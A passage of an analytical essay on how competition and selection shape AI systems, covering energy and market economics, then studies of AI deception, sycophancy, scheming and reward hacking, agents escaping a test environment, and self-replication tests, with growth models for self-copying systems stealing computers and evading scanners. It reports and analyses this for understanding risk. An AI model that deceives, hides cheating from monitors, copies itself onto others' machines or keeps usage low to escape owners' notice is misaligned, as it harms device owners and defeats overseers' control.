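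Data-centre chips were still more efficient than the Apple chip when running the same models. Nvidia's B200 gave 1.4 times as many satisfactory answers per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times as many per joule. Data centres can also process requests in batches, and a batch of 64 gave 11 to 20 times as many satisfactory answers per joule as processing requests one at a time.

Small models can save energy by handling requests that don't need a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million requests. If a perfect router sent each request to the smallest model that could handle it, small models would do 80.7% of the work and energy use would fall by 80.4%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would save 64.3%, assuming its mistakes all went to the large model. The large model handled only 16 requests at a time in the comparison, so a data centre that used bigger batches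 would probably save less by switching.

Buyers have little direct reason to care about these savings, because they see the price, not the electricity bill. As a rough illustration, suppose a 1,000-token request uses 0.24 watt-hours, the figure Google gave for a median text request. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 0.0024 cents. That is 1.2% of the price if the model costs $2 per million tokens, but 16% if it costs $0.15. Energy efficiency should therefore matter more among cheap models. It can spread among expensive models too, because a design that needs less computation also needs fewer chips, which cost much more than electricity.

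### The rebound effect

Total energy use can rise even if each answer takes less energy. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal use had grown as steam engines became more efficient, because the better engines made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to cancel the saving.

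If the energy needed for each token falls to a tenth of what it was and people use twenty times as many tokens, total energy use doubles, because 20 × 0.1 = 2. If they use only five times as many, it halves.

The change in total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If energy per unit of use and price both fall to a tenth, use rises by a factor of 10^ε and total energy changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1).

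| Elasticity | Tokens used, relative to before | Total energy, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (the comparison across OpenRouter's models) | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 2 |

Demirer and colleagues' estimate of just above one is close to the point where the saving disappears. They concluded that the Jevons paradox was unlikely to hold across the whole market in the short run, because some of the response they measured came from buyers switching sellers. The response could be larger over several years, since companies need time to invent new uses for cheap tokens and rebuild their software around them.

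The table also assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as energy use. If electricity is 2% of the price, cutting electricity use tenfold with no other savings lowers the price by just 1.8%, which would hardly change demand. A large rebound is more likely when a better algorithm reduces the need for both chips and electricity.

Total energy use is rising in any case. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres of all kinds would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 415 they used in 2024. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median text request over a year, yet its data centres used about 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. (The two periods only partly overlap, and the same data centres also run services such as search and YouTube.)

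Capital spending supports the same conclusion. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $53 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Meta's spending rose from about $39 billion to $72 billion over the same period. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites a September 2026 headline forecast by Gartner, a research company, that worldwide AI spending would grow by 49.5% that year.

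These figures show that an industry can become more efficient and capture more resources at the same time, as Lotka expected where the supply of energy can grow. They don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because more people now use AI, models can do more, and companies are building data centres for expected demand. Without the efficiency gains, the same amount of work would have taken far more electricity, but companies would probably have done less of it.

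### Separate niches

No single trait is winning across the market. Buyers mostly use cheap models for tasks that are easy or where mistakes matter little, and expensive models when they want the best answer they can get. Aubakirova and colleagues found that tokens for finance and health cost more than average, although people used relatively few of them. Role-play tokens were cheap, and people used almost as many of them as programming tokens.

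The niches overlap. Programming was the most used category, and its users favoured models near the frontier, but the average price they paid was only about the median across categories. Programmers often resend the same long files, and sellers give large discounts for repeated text.

Models also don't stay in one niche for long. An ability that only an expensive model has today may be available in a cheap one within a year or so, and buyers then expect more from both. This favours models that become more capable at prices buyers are used to paying. It gives little advantage to a model that is merely cheap, or to one that is slightly better at a hundred times the price. If models stopped improving, buyers might choose far more on price, because cheaper models could match everything an expensive one does.

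### Who captures the resources

A company can gain even when one of its models loses users. Demirer and colleagues found that each new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took demand mainly from earlier versions, with little effect on other companies' models, so Anthropic kept the users its older models lost. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seem to have found new demand instead, since both became popular without immediately taking users from rivals. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) also found that some models displaced others while some brought in new users.

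An open model, by contrast, may spread widely but earn its creator little. If open models handled 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would bring in only about 4% of the revenue, or $3 for every $70 from closed models. Much of the revenue from open models goes to the companies that run them, not to those that trained them. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies running open models by late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, and more than 20 of them sold access to some of the same models.

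A company's existing wealth can also help its models spread. Aubakirova and colleagues saw xAI's users change suddenly in November 2025, when some consumer apps were offering its model for free. We can't tell from token counts how many of those people would have chosen it at full price.

So far no company has captured the whole market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du found that the score for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to going from about two equal sellers to about five.

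The owners of the models in these studies kept the money the models brought in and decided how to spend it. They could spend it on training a replacement.

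## Does competition change how AI systems behave?

Buyers pay for AI systems that sell products, hold people's attention and finish tasks. A system can sometimes do these things better by flattering people, misleading them or taking resources it doesn't need. When a system does this, competition between systems may be the cause, but the same behaviour can also arise without it.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

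Suppose an AI agent that runs an online shop keeps renting more servers than the shop needs. Selection between systems could explain this. If shop owners tried many agents and kept the ones whose shops never crashed, agents that happened to hoard servers would spread, even if no agent changed its behaviour. Reward during training could also explain it, if the developer rewarded the agent for avoiding crashes and this taught it to hoard. Or the agent may have planned it, having worked out that spare servers would help it meet its sales target.

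The planning explanation relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many of the same things are useful for achieving very different goals. Money and computing power, for example, can help an agent whether its goal is to cure a disease or sell shoes. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" to explain why the same reasoning applies to avoiding shutdown.

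Instrumental convergence could apply to the first capable agent anyone built, because it doesn't depend on a history of competition. The agent must plan ahead, recognise that a resource would help, and have no goal or rule that outweighs the benefit. An agent that only has to translate one page, for example, would gain little from a second data centre. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that today's AI systems have narrow, context-dependent goals, unlike the lasting drives of evolved animals, and that a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is growing quickly.

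The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI would maximise expected utility, meaning that it would always choose the action with the best average outcome by its own standards, because otherwise others could exploit it. For example, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started with less money. The philosopher Adam Bales, in a paper that Riley Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute, denies that AI will necessarily avoid such exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of a system that maximises expected utility. If Bales is right, we can't deduce much about AI from pure theory. Even so, a system that doesn't maximise expected utility perfectly could still notice that more servers would be useful.

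Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by looking for different evidence:

| Explanation | What researchers should see | What should stop the hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Selection between systems | Hoarders become a larger share of the agents in use, while each agent behaves as it always did | Choosing agents without regard to crashes |
| Reward during training | One agent hoards more as its training goes on | Retraining it with a penalty for waste |
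| Planning | An agent hoards when this helps with its goal, even if training never rewarded hoarding | Giving it a goal for which spare servers are useless |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, an agent might discover hoarding by planning, training might turn it into a habit, and shop owners might then spread the agent.

### The behavioral selection model

Even if training produced a behaviour, we may not know what the system has learned to aim at. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose a way to reason about this. When developers reward a system's successful attempts, training strengthens the computations that produced them. We should therefore expect the system to develop motives that lead it to behave in ways that strengthen those same motives. Mallen and Shlegeris call this selection too, although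 it can happen inside one network without anyone copying it.

They describe a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing an automated grader. The more reward its motives bring in, the more influence they have over what the agent does after release. Three types of motive could all earn the maximum reward:

- A fitness-seeker aims at the reward itself, or at having influence after release.
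- A schemer aims at something it can achieve through that influence, such as long-term power, and earns reward to get there.
- A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing the tests in one situation and pleasing the grader in another.

Training may reward an agent less for acting on the motive its developer intended than for acting on a different one. For example, if one of ten coding tests is faulty, an honest solution passes nine, but code written to satisfy the faulty test as well passes all ten, so training pushes the agent away from honest work.

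Since all three types can behave identically in training, Mallen and Shlegeris consider how likely each is to arise. Scheming might be likely because many different long-term goals would lead to it. Fitness-seeking might be likely because the system doesn't have to work out how reward serves a distant goal. They don't expect training to produce behaviour that earns the most reward possible, because a model never learns tricks it doesn't try, and much of its behaviour still comes from the human text it learned from.

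Developers can try to separate these motives with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the system a high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, whereas a schemer should refuse so that they release it. But a system that avoids harm would refuse too, so refusing doesn't prove good intentions. To tell those two apart, developers could give the system what looks like an unwatched opportunity to misbehave, or study its internal computations, which are harder to fake than its behaviour.

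The model also distinguishes two reasons for seeking resources. An agent might gather them during a coding exercise because they help it earn reward, or it might seek long-term power that it could use only after release. Training can reinforce the first without producing the second. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change if it reflected on them.

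It can be hard to identify why an AI system behaved as it did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. One of Boudry's readers called this "functional self-preservation". METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents may have learned to seek high scores, or they may have planned a way to get a better score. METR's finding isn't evidence that selection between systems had favoured survival.

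### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In three contests, the models wrote advertisements based on Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements based on the biographies of real election candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

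For each item, the model being trained wrote two versions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used 1,024 items for training in each contest and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful content.

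The table gives the results of the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

| Contest | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
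| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. One advertisement said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A social media post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. On social media, both models encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

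The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the first training method and the deception figure from the second. Under the first method, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two different models. Percentage increases can exaggerate small changes. Llama's 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading advertisements per 1,000, while Qwen's increase on social media amounts to about 31 more misleading posts per 1,000.

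The greatest weakness is the simulated audience. El and Zou checked the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. That closely matches the simulation, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. A real customer can return a case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that training on real people's reactions might reduce dishonesty for this reason.

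The results also depended on how the audience was described. When its members had an age, sex, income and education instead of a life story, the models still learned to win. Misleading advertisements still increased by an average of 18%, and populist language by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and with each other, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would help show whether learning to win caused the dishonesty or whether any extra training of this kind would have had a similar effect. Qwen's sales results raise this question because its misleading advertisements increased even though it hardly won more customers.

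Each model learned from its own drafts, so the experiment shows the effect of reward during training, not of selection between systems. But it suggests how selection could then spread the trained models. A seller using the trained Llama would win about 56 of every 100 customers against a rival using the original, so the rival would have a reason to switch. Once both had switched, each would win about 50 again, but the extra misleading claims would remain. In Harris's model, too, deception spreads if it adds to fitness.

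Companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training models for sales or social media.

### The GPT-4o update

User approval also led OpenAI to release a model that it soon withdrew. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

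OpenAI partly blamed the mistake on a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Like El and Zou's experiment, this case involved reward during training.

Users' approval then helped OpenAI choose between versions of the model. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a secondary account, the users who tried the update also came back to ChatGPT more often.

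Users' preferences therefore acted as a selection pressure, and the public reaction then led OpenAI to reverse its choice. OpenAI did so quickly because the flattery was obvious. A model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

User approval can also determine which old models remain available. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of those users may have missed the model's flattery, but others may have preferred its writing or relied on it in their routines.

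### Chatbot personas that users spread

Users may also have helped particular chatbot characters spread. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other websites. She found people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be conscious and were preoccupied with spirals and recursion. She called these characters "Spiral Personas" and reported that they encouraged users to "awaken" more of them.

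For example, a user might publish text that others can paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character. *Persona Parasitology* calls such passages "seeds". Here the text is the replicator, and the model's weights don't have to change. If some passages led more people to copy them, and the copies kept their effect, they would meet Lewontin's conditions.

The evidence doesn't show that this happened. Lopez looked for unusual accounts, so we can't tell how common the characters were among all users. The characters may also resemble one another because the same model tends to produce them in long, mystical conversations, whether or not anyone has pasted in a seed. To test for inheritance, researchers could give seeds to some new chatbots and similar mystical passages to others, then compare the characters that appear.

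They would also need to know how many new characters each one leads to. If each character led to an average of 0.8 new ones, 1,000 characters would lead to only about 107 in the tenth round. With an average of 1.2, there would be about 6,200. We can't tell from Lopez's collection of examples which average is closer to the truth.

The word "parasitic" doesn't fit every case. Lopez thinks most of the relationships seem parasitic, but she describes many as fairly benign and says psychosis is the exception. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users may spread the characters out of misguided kindness, believing they are helping conscious beings in trouble. Even then, selection could still act on the text if some versions inspired more of this kindness than others.

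### Simulated survival and competition

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put AI agents in a simulated world where staying alive required energy. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. A food source gave an agent 50 units, and reproducing used 150. Agents could share energy, or kill others and take theirs. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive or reproduce.

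When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without prompting, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials.

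These percentages come from very few trials, apparently six for each model and condition. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when the instructions added that the agent was a player in a simulation game, but with six trials that is a drop from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went in, although they got only about half as far as they did on the safe path. An agent may refuse to enter because it expects to die before it can deliver the treasure, so refusal isn't necessarily evidence of a survival instinct.

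These results don't show selection either. In each run, the agents and their offspring all used the same model and basic instructions. Some agents stored more energy than others before reproducing, but Masumori and Ikegami didn't test whether offspring inherited such differences. The two-agent and poison tests didn't involve reproduction. The agents had the same tendencies at the start of the simulation as at the end. Masumori and Ikegami think models learn survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, where it is common.

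Imitation could therefore also explain behaviour that looks selfish. A model trained on thousands of stories about starving rivals may attack because the rivals in those stories often do. The instructions may have encouraged this, since agents were told that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it.

A simulation could test for selection by mixing GPT-4o agents with Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and giving each offspring its parent's model. If the GPT-4o agents' descendants took over by killing the others, aggression would become more common through selection, even though neither model had changed.

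Business simulations also show that competitive behaviour can appear without selection. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. Nobody had selected the agents for this behaviour or trained them for this market, so they must have worked out the pricing strategy themselves or drawn on what they had already learned.

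### Does competition favour better-behaved models?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made AI systems behave better. (Alignment means making a system act as people intend.) His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI tool that tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour in realistic conversations with a model. A second AI system scores the results. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better on these tests over 2025, even as they became more capable.

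A plausible commercial reason for this is that a company won't keep paying for a coding agent that deletes its files or lies about its work. Boudry cites Rinehart's argument as evidence that domestication is working, and adds that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models.

But the scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. Better techniques, the values of the companies' staff or fear of regulation could also explain it. Rinehart says xAI is an exception, though it competes in the same market, so competition can't be enough on its own. He also warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

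El and Zou's results and Rinehart's could both be right, because the person who chooses an AI system isn't always the one it harms. A business suffers if its coding agent misleads it, but may profit if its AI salesperson misleads customers, at least until they complain. Competition should therefore do more to make AI systems honest with the businesses that buy them than with those businesses' customers.

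Buyers also have to notice a problem before they can avoid it. A commenter quoted in *There are two distinct safety problems with handing off alignment research* makes this point about AI systems that help with safety research. People can easily see some kinds of bad behaviour, but may not notice when a system's solutions to hard problems only look good.

Companies could also train models to do well on the tests without making them safer. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that his team now has a measure to "hill-climb" on, meaning that it can keep the changes that raise the score. *From personas to intentions* warns that such training might improve a model's results without changing its underlying motives. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* reports a related problem in OpenAI's own research, where a model that was rewarded for cheating but punished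 for reasoning openly about cheating learned to cheat in ways that the researchers' monitoring missed.

One precaution is to keep some tests out of training. Anthropic describes a project in which an AI system searched for ways to correct alignment failures. The system could use three to five tests for each type of failure, but researchers held back another test to check whether the improvements carried over. A model that had merely adapted to the visible tests should do worse on the hidden one, unless the hidden test had the same weakness.

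### Would a company withhold an unsafe model?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. If OpenAI had cared only about staying ahead of its rivals, it might have released the model anyway.

The decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when another failure like it could have been especially damaging to the company. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI's test results were favourable and the only sign of a problem was the testers' unease. A company may find it easier to act on a failed test than on an impression, which is a good reason to develop tests before competition makes delay expensive.

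In a simplified example, competition could lead a company either to delay releasing a model or to release it sooner. Suppose releasing the model now would earn the company $100 million more than waiting, but there is a 2% chance of a failure that would cost it $3 billion. The expected loss is $60 million, so the company releases the model. If customers could easily switch to a rival after a failure, and this raised the potential loss to $6 billion, the expected loss would be $120 million and the company would wait. But if a rival was also about to launch a similar model, waiting might cost $200 million, and the company would release its model now.

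The company may also ignore harm to other people. If a failure would cost the company $3 billion and the public another $5 billion, the total expected loss is $160 million. This exceeds the $100 million gain from release, so waiting would be better for society, but the company would still expect to profit from release. El and Zou likewise note that the harm from deceptive AI usually falls on the public unless the law holds companies responsible.

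We don't know whether decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra are typical, because outsiders may never hear about the models that companies withhold or retrain. To work out how strongly safety affects which models spread, researchers would need the test results and release decisions for all serious candidates, including those that failed.

Even consistent testing could leave some dangerous models in use. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, ten misbehave openly and two hide their misbehaviour. If tests catch nine of the open ones and neither of the others, the share of bad models falls from 12% to about 3%, but two of the three that remain hide their misbehaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that testing models before release could favour capable schemers in this way.

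A company can also withhold only its own models. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argues that because developers in several countries can now build the most advanced systems, we are only as safe as the least safe model. He therefore wants researchers to develop safety techniques that give the companies using them a competitive advantage.

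## What would be selected among AI systems that copy themselves?

A developer controls the computers its model runs on, so it can withhold the model or shut it down. If an AI system obtained its own computers and copied itself without permission, versions good at finding machines and staying on them would become more common, whether or not they were useful to anyone.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks and with Müller's team that this would be dangerous. Boudry also finds it plausible that this will happen one day and thinks governments should probably ban self-copying systems.

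### How far tests have come

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate steps of self-copying. A model would have to get hold of its weights, obtain computing power, install a copy and keep it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

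AISI still thought that models were unlikely to copy themselves in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. A system with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. Models were also weakest at the later steps of installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI therefore concluded that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but one that can do them all may still fail to combine them.

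*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested self-replication from start to finish. AI agents broke into other computers on a network and started working copies of themselves there, and those copies could then do the same to further machines. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model running on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

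These were easy conditions. Live in the Future points out that the researchers told the agents to copy themselves, chose target machines with flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed, and left out the defences that might have detected a break-in.

Opus 4.6 installed the weights of a Qwen model rather than its own, so a parent that succeeded 81% of the time produced offspring that would succeed perhaps a third of the time. Opus's skill would produce more copies, but the copies wouldn't inherit that skill, which is a large loss in the transmission term of the Price equation.

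On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported self-replication tests involving cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, which often have poor security. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do parts of the process but struggled to complete it. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic expects small models to manage it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication* reports that none of the small models had yet copied itself unaided on real devices.

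A system that can copy itself won't necessarily try. AISI's 2025 results included no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, but Müller and colleagues cite an experiment from the same year in which they say AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. Part of the difference may come from what counts as spontaneous. An agent told to keep running no matter what, for example, has a reason to copy itself even if nobody mentions copying.

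Agents sometimes exceed their instructions. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This weakens the assumption that agents will stay within their task, although it wasn't self-copying. Selection could also occur without any agent exceeding its instructions, because a person could release a system with instructions to multiply.

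### Paying the rent

A self-copying system could rent computers or steal them. Assuming a data-centre processor rents for $2 an hour, a large system that needs eight would cost 8 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $11,520 a month to run. A small system on a home computer that draws 300 watts uses 216 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $32 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

If each system spends everything it earns on running copies the following month, its numbers grow by a simple ratio:

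**monthly growth factor = income per copy ÷ running cost per copy**

| | Large system | Small system |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly running cost | $11,520 | $32 |
| Monthly income | $17,280 | $64 |
| Monthly growth factor | 1.5 | 2 |
| Copies after a year, starting from one | 130 | 4,096 |

The large system earns 270 times as much per copy, but it would have to earn 360 times as much to keep up.

The small system's advantage depends on using computers that people already own. If it had to buy an $800 computer for every copy, it would need 25 months to save for one from its monthly surplus of $32, and the large system would multiply much faster.

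Small systems would also compete with one another for work, until income fell to the $32 needed to keep a copy running. A large system doing the same work would have gone bankrupt long before then. But a large system could keep growing after the small ones had stopped if it could do well-paid work that they couldn't.

A system could cut its costs further by copying only its instructions, a few pages of text, and buying answers from a model that a company runs. Tierra's parasites were likewise short because they used their neighbours' copying code. The system would depend on the company as much as the parasites depended on their neighbours, and the company could close its account.

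### Can an agent earn its keep?

AI agents are gaining the means to handle money. AISI examined more than 1,000 tools that connect agents to financial services and found that, up to July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of just looking up information.

An AI system with access to money won't necessarily make a profit. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Claude lost money over about a month, partly by selling things below cost, although newer models did better in a second trial. The experiment tested an agent's ability to earn, but it didn't involve selection or inheritance, because the shop's takings didn't determine whether Claude kept running and Claude didn't use them to start new AI shopkeepers.

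Making agents with different instructions pay for their own computing would add selection, because those that ran out of money would stop running. There would still be no inheritance unless the survivors spent their profits on new agents with similar instructions.

### Stealing computers

When an AI system steals computers, their owners pay for the electricity. The system's growth depends on how many machines can run it and how often it gets into them. In this example, a small and a large system each try to break into ten machines a day. The success rates against weak defences are those Air and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-27B and Opus 4.6, and the other figures are invented.

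| | Small system | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines that can run it | 30% | 1% |
| Success rate against weak defences | 33% | 81% |
| New copies a day | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Success rate against strong defences | 0.5% | 40% |
| New copies a day | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Against weak defences, the small system multiplies about 12 times as fast. The large system couldn't close that gap even if it always succeeded, because its success rate would be only three times the small system's 33%, while the small system has 30 times as many possible hosts. Against strong defences, the large system succeeds 80 times as often, which more than makes up for having fewer hosts. If owners also cleaned up 3% of the stolen machines each day, the small system would die out and the large one would keep growing.

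Better security would therefore slow the spread of both systems, so there is still reason to protect machines. But it would also increase the advantage of intelligence, so any system that survived good security would probably be more capable than one that spread without it.

Small programs also travel faster. Slammer, a 2003 worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), was 376 bytes long. At first, the number of machines it had infected doubled about every 8.5 seconds. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, is 13.5 gigabytes and takes 36 minutes to send over a 50-megabit-per-second connection.

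Anthropic expects populations of early self-copying models to take days to double. In one of its experiments, 15 television boxes costing about $55 each together ran a 26-billion-parameter model, so a single copy might need 15 hosts. At one doubling every three days, one copy would become 1,024 in a month and occupy 15,360 boxes. If defenders noticed the spread, they would have far longer to respond than they had with the Slammer worm.

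### When it pays to take less

One of Boudry's readers observed that every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it. The reader doubted that an AI system could secretly steal enough computing power to improve itself, because training advanced models takes so much. This is a good argument against a system training a better model on stolen processors, but running a copy of an existing model takes far less computing power.

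Watchful owners could also change how much computing power a successful system uses. For example, one version might use 80% of each machine's power and make 0.2 new copies a day, but last ten days on average before the owner removes it. Another might use 10%, make 0.025 copies a day and last 200 days on average. While nearly all the machines they reach are unoccupied, the first version grows by 10% a day and the second by 2%.

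As the machines fill up, more attempts to spread fail. The greedy version can replace its losses only while at least half the machines it reaches are free. The modest version needs only a fifth to be free, so by Tilman's R* rule it should eventually displace the greedy one. Selection would favour resource capture while free machines were plentiful and restraint once they were scarce.

Another reader argued that an AI system closely tied to people would likewise benefit from doing them little harm. But selection would discourage only harm that stopped the system from spreading. A program that stole passwords without slowing the computer might go unnoticed for years.

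### Does imperfect control breed resistance?

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect controls on evolving AI will select for systems that can get around them. They compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry quotes the warning and accepts it.

Suppose a million copies were loose and 100 of them had an inherited trait that hid them from a scanner. A sweep that removed 99% of the others would raise the hidden share from 0.01% to 1%. A second sweep would raise it to 50%, and a third to 99%. The three sweeps would leave only about 100 copies, but these could multiply again, and the same scanner would no longer find them.

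Doctors reduce this risk by combining drugs, since a germ that resists one may not resist another. Defenders could combine scanners in the same way. If two unrelated scanners each missed one copy in 10,000, only about one in 100 million would escape both.

The analogy also assumes that the copies differ. Bacteria can't avoid mutating, but a computer can copy a file exactly and check the result. If all million copies were identical, the sweeps would have no resistant type to favour, although some copies might still survive because of where they were.

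In other ways, AI could be harder to control than bacteria. The NESS (2026) argues that AI systems could design their own ways around controls. A system might work out why a scanner had caught related copies and rewrite its own tools. That takes considerable ability, so controls could favour intelligence here too. Changing the model itself would be harder. Training a model usually needs much more memory than running it, so a copy on a home computer might be able to change only its instructions and software.

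Defenders can also adapt faster than doctors. A new antibiotic often takes more than a decade to develop, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. But many cheap household devices rarely receive updates, so their flaws may last as long as the devices do.

### The record of computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. They have been spreading since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to avoid detection, yet they haven't taken over the internet. He expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which well-behaved AI systems would help to hunt feral ones. He thinks feral AI would threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very unlikely.

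Viruses and worms have still done serious damage. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, and another program, NotPetya, caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. But Boudry is right that civilisation has coped with them.

The main objection is that these programs couldn't adapt themselves as a capable AI system might. A virus that alters its own code usually changes how the code looks but not what it can do. If defenders repair the flaw it exploits, it can't find another, and somebody has to write a new version. Most viruses don't mutate at all, so their history is weak evidence about programs that could evolve.

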